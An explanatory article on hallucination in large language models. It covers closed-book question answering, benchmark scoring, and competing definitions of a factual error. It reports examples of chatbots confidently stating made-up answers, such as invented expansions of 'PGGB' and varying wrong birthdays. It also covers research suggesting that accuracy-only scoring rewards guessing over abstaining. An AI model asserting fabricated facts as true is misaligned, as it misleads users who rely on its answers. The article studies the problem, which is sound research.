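# Hallucination in large language models: what counts as a factual error, and how closed-book question answering measures it

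## How a language model answers a question with nothing to look up

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer factual questions fluently, but some of their answers are false. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact, though they disagree about exactly what the word covers. A common way to measure hallucination is to ask a model short questions with known answers, without giving it any documents or a search engine. Interpreting the results requires knowing roughly how a model arrives at an answer without these sources.

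### From predicting text to answering

Take the question of where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born. The correct answer is Florence. A language model has no entry for Conti that a person could open and read. It has a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

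p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1})

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. At each position, the network scores every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

In the same paper, Petroni and colleagues had BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, fill in the blank at the end of "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". BERT fills blanks using the words on both sides, whereas a chatbot's model only predicts forwards, but the two tasks are nearly the same when the blank ends the sentence. The model ranked Rome first and Florence second, both with a rounded log probability of −1.8, followed by Naples (−1.9), Milan (−2.4) and Bologna (−2.5). Read as natural logarithms, these give about 17% each for Rome and Florence and 15% for Naples. All five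 candidates are Italian cities, so the model had the right kind of word and the right country, but it gave the top three cities nearly equal probabilities.

These probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run a huge body of text through the network and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the actual next token receives a higher probability. Nobody has to label the sentences as true or false. Facts enter the weights as a by-product, and researchers call the facts a model can produce from its weights its parametric knowledge. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better on facts whose answer word occurred often in the training text, but they found no such relationship for the number of times the subject was mentioned. If the same pattern holds here, a model's success with Conti would depend more on how often "Florence" appeared in its training text than on how often Conti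 did.

Pretraining yields a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question about Conti, a base model may well produce a second quiz question, since many web pages list quiz questions one after another. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further, for instance on sample conversations and people's ratings of its replies, until it responds to questions with answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that developers often also want this stage to reduce hallucinations. Several post-training methods do so, but none has eliminated them.

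The last step is decoding, which picks tokens from the probabilities. The simplest rule always takes the most likely token. For Conti, it outputs "Rome", which is false, although Florence was almost as likely. Another rule draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so Rome and Florence would each appear about one time in six. Under either rule, the reader sees one city and no probabilities. When BERT-large completed "Adolphe Adam died in", it gave Paris a probability of about 60% and London about 3%, but a reader shown only "Paris" for Adam and "Rome" for Conti could not tell that the model gave the first answer a much higher probability.

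For longer answers, the model repeats the procedure, and each token depends on those already chosen. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. This variation is roughly what one would expect from random draws when no date is much more probable than the others.

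Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Writing the steps changes the probabilities of the final answer and often improves it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects. One small Llama model's score, measured by matching text, rose from 30.3% to 35.1%. The model still looks nothing up, because the steps come from the same weights as the answer. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, but in one of the paper's examples a model answered "during the summer" both with and without written steps.

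### One question, three set-ups

A tester can put the Conti question to a model in three ways. In reading comprehension, the model receives a passage that contains the answer, such as an encyclopedia paragraph on Conti's life, and has to find the word "Florence" in it. The best-known test of this kind is *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), for which crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a span, a continuous stretch of text in the passage. The workers could see the passage as they wrote, so some of their questions make sense only to a reader who can see it too. For example, "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" is unclear without the passage, because the reader can't tell which faculty is meant.

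In open-book answering with search, the model receives the question and access to a collection of documents or the web, and it has to find the right page before it can read it. Reading comprehension is the easier open-book case because the model is given the relevant passage along with the question.

In closed-book question answering, the model receives only the question. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) introduced the name and compared the model to a student who has to memorise everything before the exam.

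Current evaluations keep these set-ups apart, because a model's standing in one is a poor guide to its standing in another. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models of 2025 on separate sets of questions for each. Five of them illustrate the spread (percentage of responses judged accurate):

| Model | Document supplied | Search | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
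| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT 5 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 | 57.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT 5 mini | 58.3 | 67.9 | 16.0 |

The gap between two columns does not measure what a search tool adds, because the questions differ from column to column. The document column is also based on long written responses, and the closed-book column on short answers. Comparing models within a column is safer, and their order changes a good deal from one column to another. GPT o3 came fourth of the 15 models closed-book and fourteenth with a document supplied. GPT 5 mini came seventh with search and fourteenth closed-book. The closed-book figures are also worse than they would be in everyday use, because the builders kept only questions that a group of open models had found difficult.

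### Where the closed-book test came from

The idea that a language model could store facts became a research programme in 2019. Petroni and colleagues collected facts from existing databases, rewrote each one as a sentence with a blank, and counted a fact as stored if the model ranked the right word first. They did not train the models further. On about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, BERT-large succeeded 32.3% of the time on average. It succeeded 74.5% of the time for relations that pair one thing with exactly one other, such as a country and its capital, and 24.3% of the time for relations in which both sides can have several partners.

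Some of the correct answers were guesses. A baseline that always gave the most common answers for a relation, ignoring the subject, scored 22.0%. The test also allowed only single-token answers, which ruled out most full names and dates. On 305 SQuAD questions that made sense without their passages, BERT-large scored 17.4%, against 37.5% for DrQA, which searches Wikipedia and reads what it finds. Still, BERT-large had stored a fair number of facts, although it wasn't built to do so.

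Roberts and colleagues used ordinary questions instead of fill-in-the-blank sentences. Their model, Google's T5, had learned in pretraining to restore missing pieces of text in documents. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrow task) on pairs of questions and answers, without any supporting documents. Validation accuracy usually levelled off after a few hundred of the 20,000 training steps. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly taught the model the form of the task, and that it had already learned the facts in pretraining.

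Two existing question datasets became the standard closed-book tests. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) gathered more than 300,000 real queries to the Google search engine and had annotators mark the answer, where there was one, on a Wikipedia page. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) took about 95,000 questions from quiz websites and then collected documents containing the answers. Both were meant as reading tests, but the people who wrote the questions weren't looking at a passage, so most of the questions still make sense without one.

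Larger T5 models scored higher. The smallest, with 220 million parameters, answered 25.9% of Natural Questions and 23.8% of TriviaQA correctly, while the largest, with 11 billion, answered 32.6% and 42.3%. Extra pretraining on Wikipedia sentences with a name or date blanked out raised the largest model's scores to 34.8% and 51.0%. The best open-book system in Roberts and colleagues' comparison scored 41.5% and 57.9%, about 7 points higher on each. They also noted a drawback of their closed-book model. An open-book system can usually point to the document it used, but theirs gave no indication of where an answer came from and produced realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

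### What a benchmark item contains, and how to score it

An item in a closed-book test consists of a question, a reference answer and a scoring rule. One question in Natural Questions is "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", and the reference answer is "jet-black". The usual scoring rule is exact match. The scoring program puts the model's answer and the reference answer in lower case, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and gives credit only if the two are then identical. Joshi and colleagues loosened this rule for TriviaQA by also accepting the alternative names that Wikipedia lists for the answer.

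Whether an answer counts as correct can depend on the scoring rule. Most closed-book studies use a version of Natural Questions that accepts a match with any one of the reference answers, so "Ringo Starr" gets full credit for "Who are the members of the Beatles?" Roberts and colleagues also ran a stricter version, in which the model had to name all four members.

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, with one verdict per question. This is crude for lists, which three other measures score item by item. Suppose a model is asked which countries border Luxembourg and answers "Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland". The reference answer is Belgium, France and Germany.

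- Precision is the share of the items given that are correct. Two of the four are, so precision is 2/4, or 0.50.
- Recall is the share of the reference items that the model gave. It gave two of the three, so the recall score is 2/3, or about 0.67.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to about 0.57.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot earn a high F1 by listing every country in Europe. But a higher F1 does not always mean fewer falsehoods. A model that answers only "Belgium" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, which gives an F1 of 0.50. The first answer scored higher, at 0.57, even though it named two countries that do not border Luxembourg. Anyone using a list test to study hallucination therefore needs to see the precision as well, including for MultiSpanQA, a reading test with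 several answers per question.

In SQuAD and TriviaQA, F1 has a second use: it measures how many words a single answer shares with the reference. Rajpurkar and colleagues describe a case where one person marked "monsoon trough" and another marked "movement of the monsoon trough". If the first is the reference, the second scores 0 on exact match but 0.67 on word-level F1, because two of its four words (leaving out "the") are in the reference and no reference word is missing.

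### What the closed-book setting isolates

A false answer in an open-book test can occur because the search returned the wrong page, the page contained an error, or the model misread a correct page. Correct answers are ambiguous too, because a model can copy "Florence" from a passage without having any information about Conti in its weights.

When a question comes with a passage, the right answer may be a false statement. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) includes a test that replaces the true answer in a document with a random name of the same type. If the altered passage gives Conti's birthplace as Vienna, the model must answer "Vienna" to be marked correct. The test measures faithfulness to the source, which can improve while factual accuracy declines. When developers trained the small model Mistral-7B to follow instructions, its average on the leaderboard's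 faithfulness tasks rose from 38.6 to 43.3, while its average on the factual tasks, which include closed-book questions, fell from 55.4 to 50.7.

Without sources, a model's answer depends only on the wording of the question, the weights and the decoding rule. The closed-book questions that Cheng and colleagues use on the FACTS Leaderboard all have answers in Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in pretraining, so a model that answers one wrongly probably had a chance to learn the fact.

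Petroni and colleagues found that rewording the sentence used to test a relation could raise or lower a model's score, and they treat their results as a lower bound on what the weights contain. A model that completes one sentence about Conti with "Rome" might complete another with "Florence", which is correct. The second answer would be a reason to raise an estimate of the model's parametric knowledge, but "Rome" would still be a false statement produced without help from any document.

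## What "hallucination" means: the competing definitions

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination, mostly because they compare answers with different things: a supplied document, the world or the model's training data. Suppose a passage wrongly gives Conti's birthplace as Vienna and a model correctly answers "Florence". Some researchers would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, and others wouldn't. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) opens with a similar case, in which a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Researchers also disagree about whether a model that admits to being unsure can hallucinate.

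### Unfaithful to a source

An early definition comes from research on summarization, where the model has a document to follow. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if it contains a span that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document are allowed.

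One of their examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan only as Goldsmith's likely main rival, so this is an intrinsic hallucination, which misuses material from the document. Another system named the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith". The name Nigel doesn't appear in the article, so this is an extrinsic hallucination, which brings in material from outside.

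Trained annotators, three to a summary, checked 2,500 one-sentence summaries of 500 such articles. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. The rest were true additions, which Maynez and colleagues call "factual hallucinations" and accept where they make a better summary. For instance, one model correctly dated the mayoral election to 2016, although the article did not give the year. The journalist who wrote the reference summary had added the same date.

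*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee et al., 2022) extended the definition to translation, dialogue and other tasks. It defines hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic ones cannot be verified from it. The definition is meant to separate faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. For example, a doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's form needs what is on the form, and a plausible addition could be dangerous.

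The definition has some odd results outside such tasks. Ji and colleagues treat it as a form of hallucination when a model reproduces a real email address that it memorised in training, because the address was not in the source. They also found no standard definition for systems that write their own answers to questions. Papers on those systems mostly treated world knowledge as the source, which makes "unfaithful to the source" mean little more than "false".

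### Factuality and faithfulness

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, made that change explicit. They argue that people now use language models as general assistants, and that the mistakes of these assistants are mostly factual. They therefore divide hallucination into two types. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or makes a claim that nobody can verify. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or from the supplied text, or contradicts itself. Their examples show how much this takes in:

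- **Factual contradiction:** a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone.
- **Factual fabrication:** a model blames the building of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.
- **Instruction inconsistency:** a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris.
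- **Context inconsistency:** a text places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary places it in mountain ranges.
- **Logical inconsistency:** a model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

The reply about Paris is true, but it still counts as a hallucination because the user wanted a translation. A single hallucination rate based on this scheme would mix ignored instructions with invented facts, so a tester has to report the two types separately. Only the factuality type matches what most people mean when they say a chatbot made something up.

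### A confident, plausible falsehood

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a narrower definition in their *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describing hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for context. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, similarly describe a model that states incorrect "facts" with high confidence.

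This wording excludes gibberish, correct guesses and wrong answers that come with an honest warning. It doesn't settle every case, since a long response may contain several claims, some of them vague. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem in their mathematics. They take a set of plausible responses and assume that each one belongs either to the valid responses V or to the errors E. The model's error rate is the total probability that it gives to responses in E:

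err = p̂(E)

Here p̂ is the probability distribution that the model has learned. The argument holds however the borderline cases are classified, just as the theory of image classification can cover telling dogs from cats without deciding how to label photographs that contain both. A theorem about how often pretrained models must err can therefore leave the borderline cases undecided, but anyone who wants to count a real model's errors has to decide what belongs in E.

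E can also include mistakes that few people would call hallucinations. One of the paper's results concerns an older kind of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It can't determine whether "completely out of" should be followed by "his mind" or "her mind", because the deciding pronoun came earlier in the sentence. Kalai and colleagues count its wrong completions as hallucinations and give a rate of at least one half.

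Abstentions such as "I don't know" belong to V, so a model that always abstained would never hallucinate, though it would be useless. Some other formal definitions don't make this allowance. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, sets out one from a paper called *Hallucination is Inevitable*. It assumes a function f that gives the one correct output f(s) for every input s. With h[i] standing for the model after training stage i, the model hallucinates if at every stage there is some input on which it differs from f:

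for every i there is an s such that h[i](s) ≠ f(s)

The paper proves that every computable language model hallucinates in this sense, by constructing an f that differs from the model's output at each stage. Under this definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination wherever f gives a substantive answer. The proof therefore shows that no model can be right about everything, which is much weaker than showing that every model must confidently state falsehoods.

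### Unsupported by the training data

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input, and they object to making truth part of the definition. Suppose a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 describes the Tokyo Games of 2021. That answer has been wrong since the Paris Games of 2024, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues class it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. A model does hallucinate if it describes the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist, because its training data contains nothing about any such shop.

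They argue partly that judging truth requires an outside authority, which may be hard to find or controversial, whereas the training data is a fixed point of comparison. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) attributes a similar view to Augenstein and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that a response is a hallucination if it doesn't match the evidence the model was supposed to use. Bang and colleagues add that the two problems have different remedies. Teaching a model to abstain reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while connecting it to a search engine supplies facts it lacked.

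Their definition also changes the meaning of "extrinsic". Maynez and colleagues counted the year 2016 as an extrinsic hallucination because the article did not contain it. Bang and colleagues use the term for output that is inconsistent with the training data, so a correct date that the model had learned in pretraining would not be a hallucination. The memorised email address, which Ji and colleagues count as a hallucination, would not be one under the newer definition either, because it reproduces the training data.

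Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. The main difficulty is that training data contains many false claims, so a model that repeats a conspiracy theory from a web forum is not hallucinating under this definition. The distinction may help a developer decide whether to clean the data or change the training, but it is of little use to a reader who has been told something false.

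The definition works best where researchers control what a model learns from. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) studies a training method that limits how much any one example can influence a model. It defines a hallucination as a claim that the training data does not support, so a correct claim does not count as one if it appears anywhere in that data. The experiments test how well models learn facts from texts they have not seen before, so those texts are the relevant comparison. The paper uses the term "finetuning hallucinations" for true facts that a model learned in pretraining but that are missing from the fine-tuning texts.

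Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, adopt part of this view. Their main definition covers plausible responses that are factually inaccurate or disconnected from the context. They then add a special case, "procedural hallucination", for true statements without support. Let D be the set of all true statements about the world, and X the part of D that is in the training data. A response is a procedural hallucination if

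- every statement in the response belongs to D, and
- no item in X supports any of those statements.

Their reason is that such a response is right by coincidence, so it gives no grounds for trusting the model's next one. This conflicts with their general rule, which counts a response to a question q as a hallucination exactly when it lies outside F(q), the set of acceptable answers. A correctly guessed birthday is inside F(q), so it is a hallucination only under the special case.

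### Hallucination as one kind of error

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) is a closed-book benchmark of 827 questions in Arabic. Alansari and Luqman keep the division into factual and faithfulness hallucinations but separate both from ordinary error. In their definition, a model hallucinates when it asserts an unsupported real-world fact, and other incorrect outputs are only errors. If a model expresses uncertainty while giving a wrong answer, the annotators count the answer as an error, not a hallucination, because the model did not present it as fact.

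Under the rules for annotators, a made-up answer to an unanswerable question is a factual hallucination, and a misreading of the question is a faithfulness hallucination. "I don't know" and cautious answers are neither, but an answer containing a phrase such as "many people believe" counts as a factual hallucination. Alansari and Luqman give no reason for this rule, and such phrases are hard to distinguish from caution. "Many people believe that Edison invented the light bulb" is literally true, though it could easily leave a reader believing the myth.

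They treat a correct answer that includes a false detail as "no hallucination" and mark the false part separately as a partial hallucination. Kalai and colleagues would count the same response as an error, since their set E includes any plausible response with at least one falsehood. The difference matters for models that give longer answers. When both were asked for brief answers, Claude Opus averaged 24.6 words per response and GPT-o3 averaged 5.2, so Claude Opus had far more opportunity to make an incidental mistake.

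### Six hard cases

The table applies the definitions to six closed-book answers. We assume that the training data contains nothing about the birthday in the first row, and that no training text gives Rome as Conti's birthplace. The "Unsupported by training data" column follows Bang and colleagues, because Li and colleagues use lack of support only as a special case.

| Answer | Unfaithful to a source | Factuality or faithfulness | Confident falsehood | Unsupported by training data | Unsupported claim of fact |
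|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess: the correct birthday of an obscure person | No source | No | No | Yes | No |
| Myth from the training data: "Edison invented the light bulb" | No source | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outdated fact: Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics | No source | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hedged falsehood: "I'm not sure, but I think Conti was born in Rome" | No source | Yes | No | Yes | No |
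| Counting slip: "'Strawberry' contains two Rs" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Rome" for Conti, from a model that answers "Florence" to another wording | No source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The training-data definition classifies the lucky guess, the myth and the outdated fact differently from the three definitions that depend on truth. The myth is probably the most important case in practice. Under the training-data definition, a model could repeat every popular misconception in its training data and have a hallucination rate of zero. Huang and colleagues use the Edison answer as an example of an "imitative falsehood", a false statement that a model repeats because it was common in the training data. Kalai and colleagues likewise accept that falsehoods in the data can cause hallucinations.

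Whether the hedged falsehood counts as a hallucination depends on whether the definition requires confidence. Huang and colleagues don't require it, so the answer counts because the mention of Rome conflicts with the facts, hedged or not. It also counts under the definition based on training data, since a hedge doesn't add support there. It doesn't count under the other two definitions. However, Kalai and colleagues' scoring doesn't yet account for hedging. They sort responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining, and leave phrases such as "I would guess" to later work.

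Miscounting the Rs in "strawberry" counts as a hallucination under all the definitions, though partly by accident. The word is in the question, so the answer contradicts its own input, and the question can serve as the source. Kalai and colleagues count letter-counting mistakes as hallucinations and attribute them to models reading text as tokens rather than letters. Alansari and Luqman's wording fits less well, because the number of Rs in a word is hardly a "real-world fact" in the usual sense, but they include 37 calculation questions and report hallucination rates for them.

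In the last row, the model can produce the right answer but still gives a wrong one. Alansari and Luqman found a real case in which some models correctly answered that cracking one's fingers causes no disease, but suggested a possible link to arthritis when the question mentioned it. The second answer is false even though the models answered the first question correctly, so it is a hallucination under the definitions based on truth. It might not be one under the training-data definition, since the arthritis myth is common, but "Rome" would be if all the training texts gave Florence. When a model can produce the right answer and doesn't, Bang and colleagues call the cause a modelling error, as opposed to a gap in the data.

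*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* could lead to a different verdict. It defines hallucination as inaccurate internal modelling of the world that shows in the output, and it excludes errors that can occur even when the internal model is correct. "Rome" may be one of the excluded errors if the weights hold the right birthplace but the wording of the question doesn't elicit it. A tester who sees only the two answers cannot tell whether the weights hold the right birthplace.

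### Which definitions a closed-book test can apply

A closed-book question comes without a document, so the source-based definition applies only when the question itself contains the material, as in the counting case. The factuality half of Huang and colleagues' scheme is easy to use because a tester can compare each answer with a reference answer. Some of the faithfulness half also applies, because a model can misread a question or contradict itself even without a document.

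A test for confident falsehoods needs some way to judge confidence. Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and used the share of incorrect responses as the hallucination rate. This measure is reasonable when a model replies with only a name or date, which a reader will take as a statement of fact, but less so when the model adds that it is guessing.

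The training-data definition is the hardest to apply, because outside testers can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this in two ways. One of their tests uses questions generated from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have learned from. Another uses questions about invented things, which are presumably absent from the training data, so the model should decline to answer. They generate new questions for each evaluation, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

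The Wikipedia test measures agreement with Wikipedia, whereas the definition behind it concerns support in the training data. An unsupported guess that happens to match Wikipedia therefore passes, although it is a hallucination under the definition, and a myth that contradicts Wikipedia fails even if another page in the training data supports it. A factuality test with Wikipedia as its reference would measure nearly the same thing. The test with invented entities is closer to the definition, because a detailed description of a nonexistent bookshop is false and has no support in the training data.

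Exact match can't distinguish hallucination from error, so someone has to read the whole response. If the correct answer is "Florence", exact match gives zero to "Rome", "I'm not sure, but I think Rome" and even "I think Florence". Alansari and Luqman had people label the answers of 17 models. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual hallucination, at 25.15%, and the Arabic model Noon had the highest, at 85.01%. These rates don't represent ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that models had trouble with. Of 1,153 questions that had passed quality checks, they kept only the 327 on which at least three of the models hallucinated, and they wrote another 500 modelled on the failures they had seen.

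Their instruction to answer briefly and without additional details may also have affected the share of answers given each label. A model that follows it closely may leave out the remark that would have changed an answer's label from hallucination to error.

For short closed-book answers, the workable definition of "hallucination" is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Applying it requires judging whether the answer is true and whether the model stated it as fact, but does not require access to the training data.

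### The dispute over the word

The word "hallucination" comes from the Latin *hallucinari*, to wander in the mind, and psychiatrists later used it for perceptions without an external cause. In computing it first had a favourable sense. Ji and colleagues trace this sense to computer vision, where researchers wanted programs to "hallucinate" plausible detail, for example to sharpen a low-resolution image. They defend the later, unfavourable use for text on the grounds that a hallucinated sentence reads as if it rested on something real, much as a psychological hallucination feels real to the person who has it.

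One objection to the term "hallucination" is that a language model has no senses, so it can't misperceive anything. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the psychological term for filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive. This suits closed-book answers better, because the model fails to produce a fact from its weights and produces something else. Even some writers who keep "hallucination" use both terms. Kalai and colleagues write of "confabulated acronyms", and Bang and colleagues use the verb "confabulate" for the model that described Storyhouse.

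The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater rejected both "hallucination" and "confabulation" in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They take "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar does care, because he wants to hide the truth. Hicks and his co-authors argue that ChatGPT is built to produce convincing text and works the same way whether the result is true or false, whereas "hallucination" and "confabulation" suggest that something has gone wrong when it is false. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which isn't, and they hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

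The argument is strong against a base model that has only learned to continue text, but weaker against models with further training. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which a model's internal activity carried information about whether its own statements were true. A model's behaviour can also depend on how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and had an error rate above three quarters, while GPT-5-mini abstained much more often and made many fewer errors, with only slightly lower accuracy. Random abstention would have reduced correct and wrong answers in the same proportion. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that a system can track truth to some extent without caring about it, and these results don't settle whether "caring" applies to a model at all.

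Counting false answers can't measure bullshit in their sense, because an answer given with indifference to truth is bullshit whether it is a correct "Florence" or an incorrect "Rome".

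## When a short answer is factually wrong

A short answer is a fragment, and the question supplies the rest of the statement. "Columbus" on its own is neither true nor false, but in reply to "What is the largest city in Ohio?" it states that Columbus is Ohio's largest city, which is true. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) report in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* that exact match and a language model grader both marked this answer wrong. The reference answer was Cleveland, which used to be the largest city.

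### Truth, agreement with the reference, and the match

A mark of "wrong" merges three judgements: whether the answer is false, whether it differs in meaning from the reference answer, and whether the scoring rule fails to match the two. Only falsehood makes an answer a factual error. The judgements often agree, as in the last row of this table, but any two of them can disagree.

| Question | Reference answer | Model's answer | True? | Same meaning as the reference? | Exact match |
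|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest city in Ohio | Cleveland | Columbus | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Largest ethnic group in Mexico | K'iche' | K'iche' | No | Yes | Right |
| Owner of the Paris metro station Villiers | RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens) | RATP Group | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Beaufort number for a gale | 8 | 9 | No | No | Wrong |

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) report the faulty Mexican reference answer in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. The correct answer is Mestizos, so a model gains the point only by repeating the mistake. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) give the metro example in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*. They note that crediting similar spelling would not help, because the wrong answer "Paris" is spelled more like the reference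 answer than "RATP Group" is.

A loose rule can also accept an answer that differs from the reference. If the reference is "Florence" and a program only checks whether that word appears in the response, it will mark "Conti was born in Rome, not Florence" as correct.

### Ambiguous questions

Many questions have more than one reading. A model asked when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out could reasonably answer 4 November 2001, when it premiered in London, or 16 November 2001, when it reached cinemas. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from the open version of Natural Questions. The workers found more than one answer to about half of the development questions and 56% of the test questions.

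In a sample of 100 questions, the most common source of ambiguity was an event that could be understood in different ways. Two characters in *Grey's Anatomy*, for example, marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. Other questions could refer to more than one person, such as the American footballer Clay Matthews Jr. or his son Clay Matthews III. Often the second reading was not apparent from the wording, and workers found it only by reading several pages. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates this knowledge-dependent ambiguity from the kind that anyone can see in the question itself, such as "Who won?"

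The measured rate of ambiguity depends partly on how hard people look for it. When two workers answered the same questions independently, the F1 between their sets of answers was only 60.8. Agreement was higher after other workers had reviewed the answers. On a sample of 50, Min and colleagues' own answers had an F1 of 89.0 against the reviewed ones.

When counting factual errors, it seems fair to call an answer false only if it is false on every reasonable reading of the question, though people will disagree about which readings are reasonable. For example, Kamalloo and colleagues treat "Jack Nicholson" as a false answer to "who won the oscar for best actor in 1975?" because he won in 1976. But he won for a film released in 1975, and people often date the awards by the year of the films.

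Some questions are clear but have more acceptable answers than anyone could list. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted the United States Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly in the United States, although it was not among the reference answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* leaves such questions out when it scores the quality of responses.

### Questions whose answers change

*HoH* (2025) divides time-sensitive questions into those that specify a time, such as who governed a country in 2010, and those about the present, such as who governs it now. The answer to a question with a stated date stays the same, but a reply about the present can be true one month and false the next, so a tester has to check it against the facts on the day the model gave it.

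An outdated answer, such as naming Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, is a factual error for the person who asked. But if the fact changed after the model's training data ended, the error is poor evidence that the model failed to retain something from its training.

Test builders have dealt with this in two ways. Some keep the reference answers current. *FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that includes some about fast-changing facts, and its builders committed to updating the answers regularly. Others write the date into the question. In *ListQA*, a test with lists as answers, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) ask which Flying Star Cafe locations opened from 2000 to 2024 instead of asking for the chain's locations. The answers to dated questions don't change, but such questions test knowledge of the past and reveal little about whether a model is up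 to date.

### Questions with a false assumption

A model makes a factual error when it answers a question as though a false assumption in it were true, even if the answer would be correct in another context. For example, answering "1876" to the question "In which year did Thomas Edison invent the telephone?" amounts to claiming that Edison invented it that year, when 1876 is the year of Alexander Graham Bell's patent. A correct reply would point out that Edison did not invent the telephone, but a scoring program that expects a year would give that reply no credit.

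FreshQA includes questions with false premises. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026), which studied how quickly answers go out of date, used all 453 FreshQA questions labelled as having a true premise. That suggests that about a quarter of FreshQA's questions have a false one.

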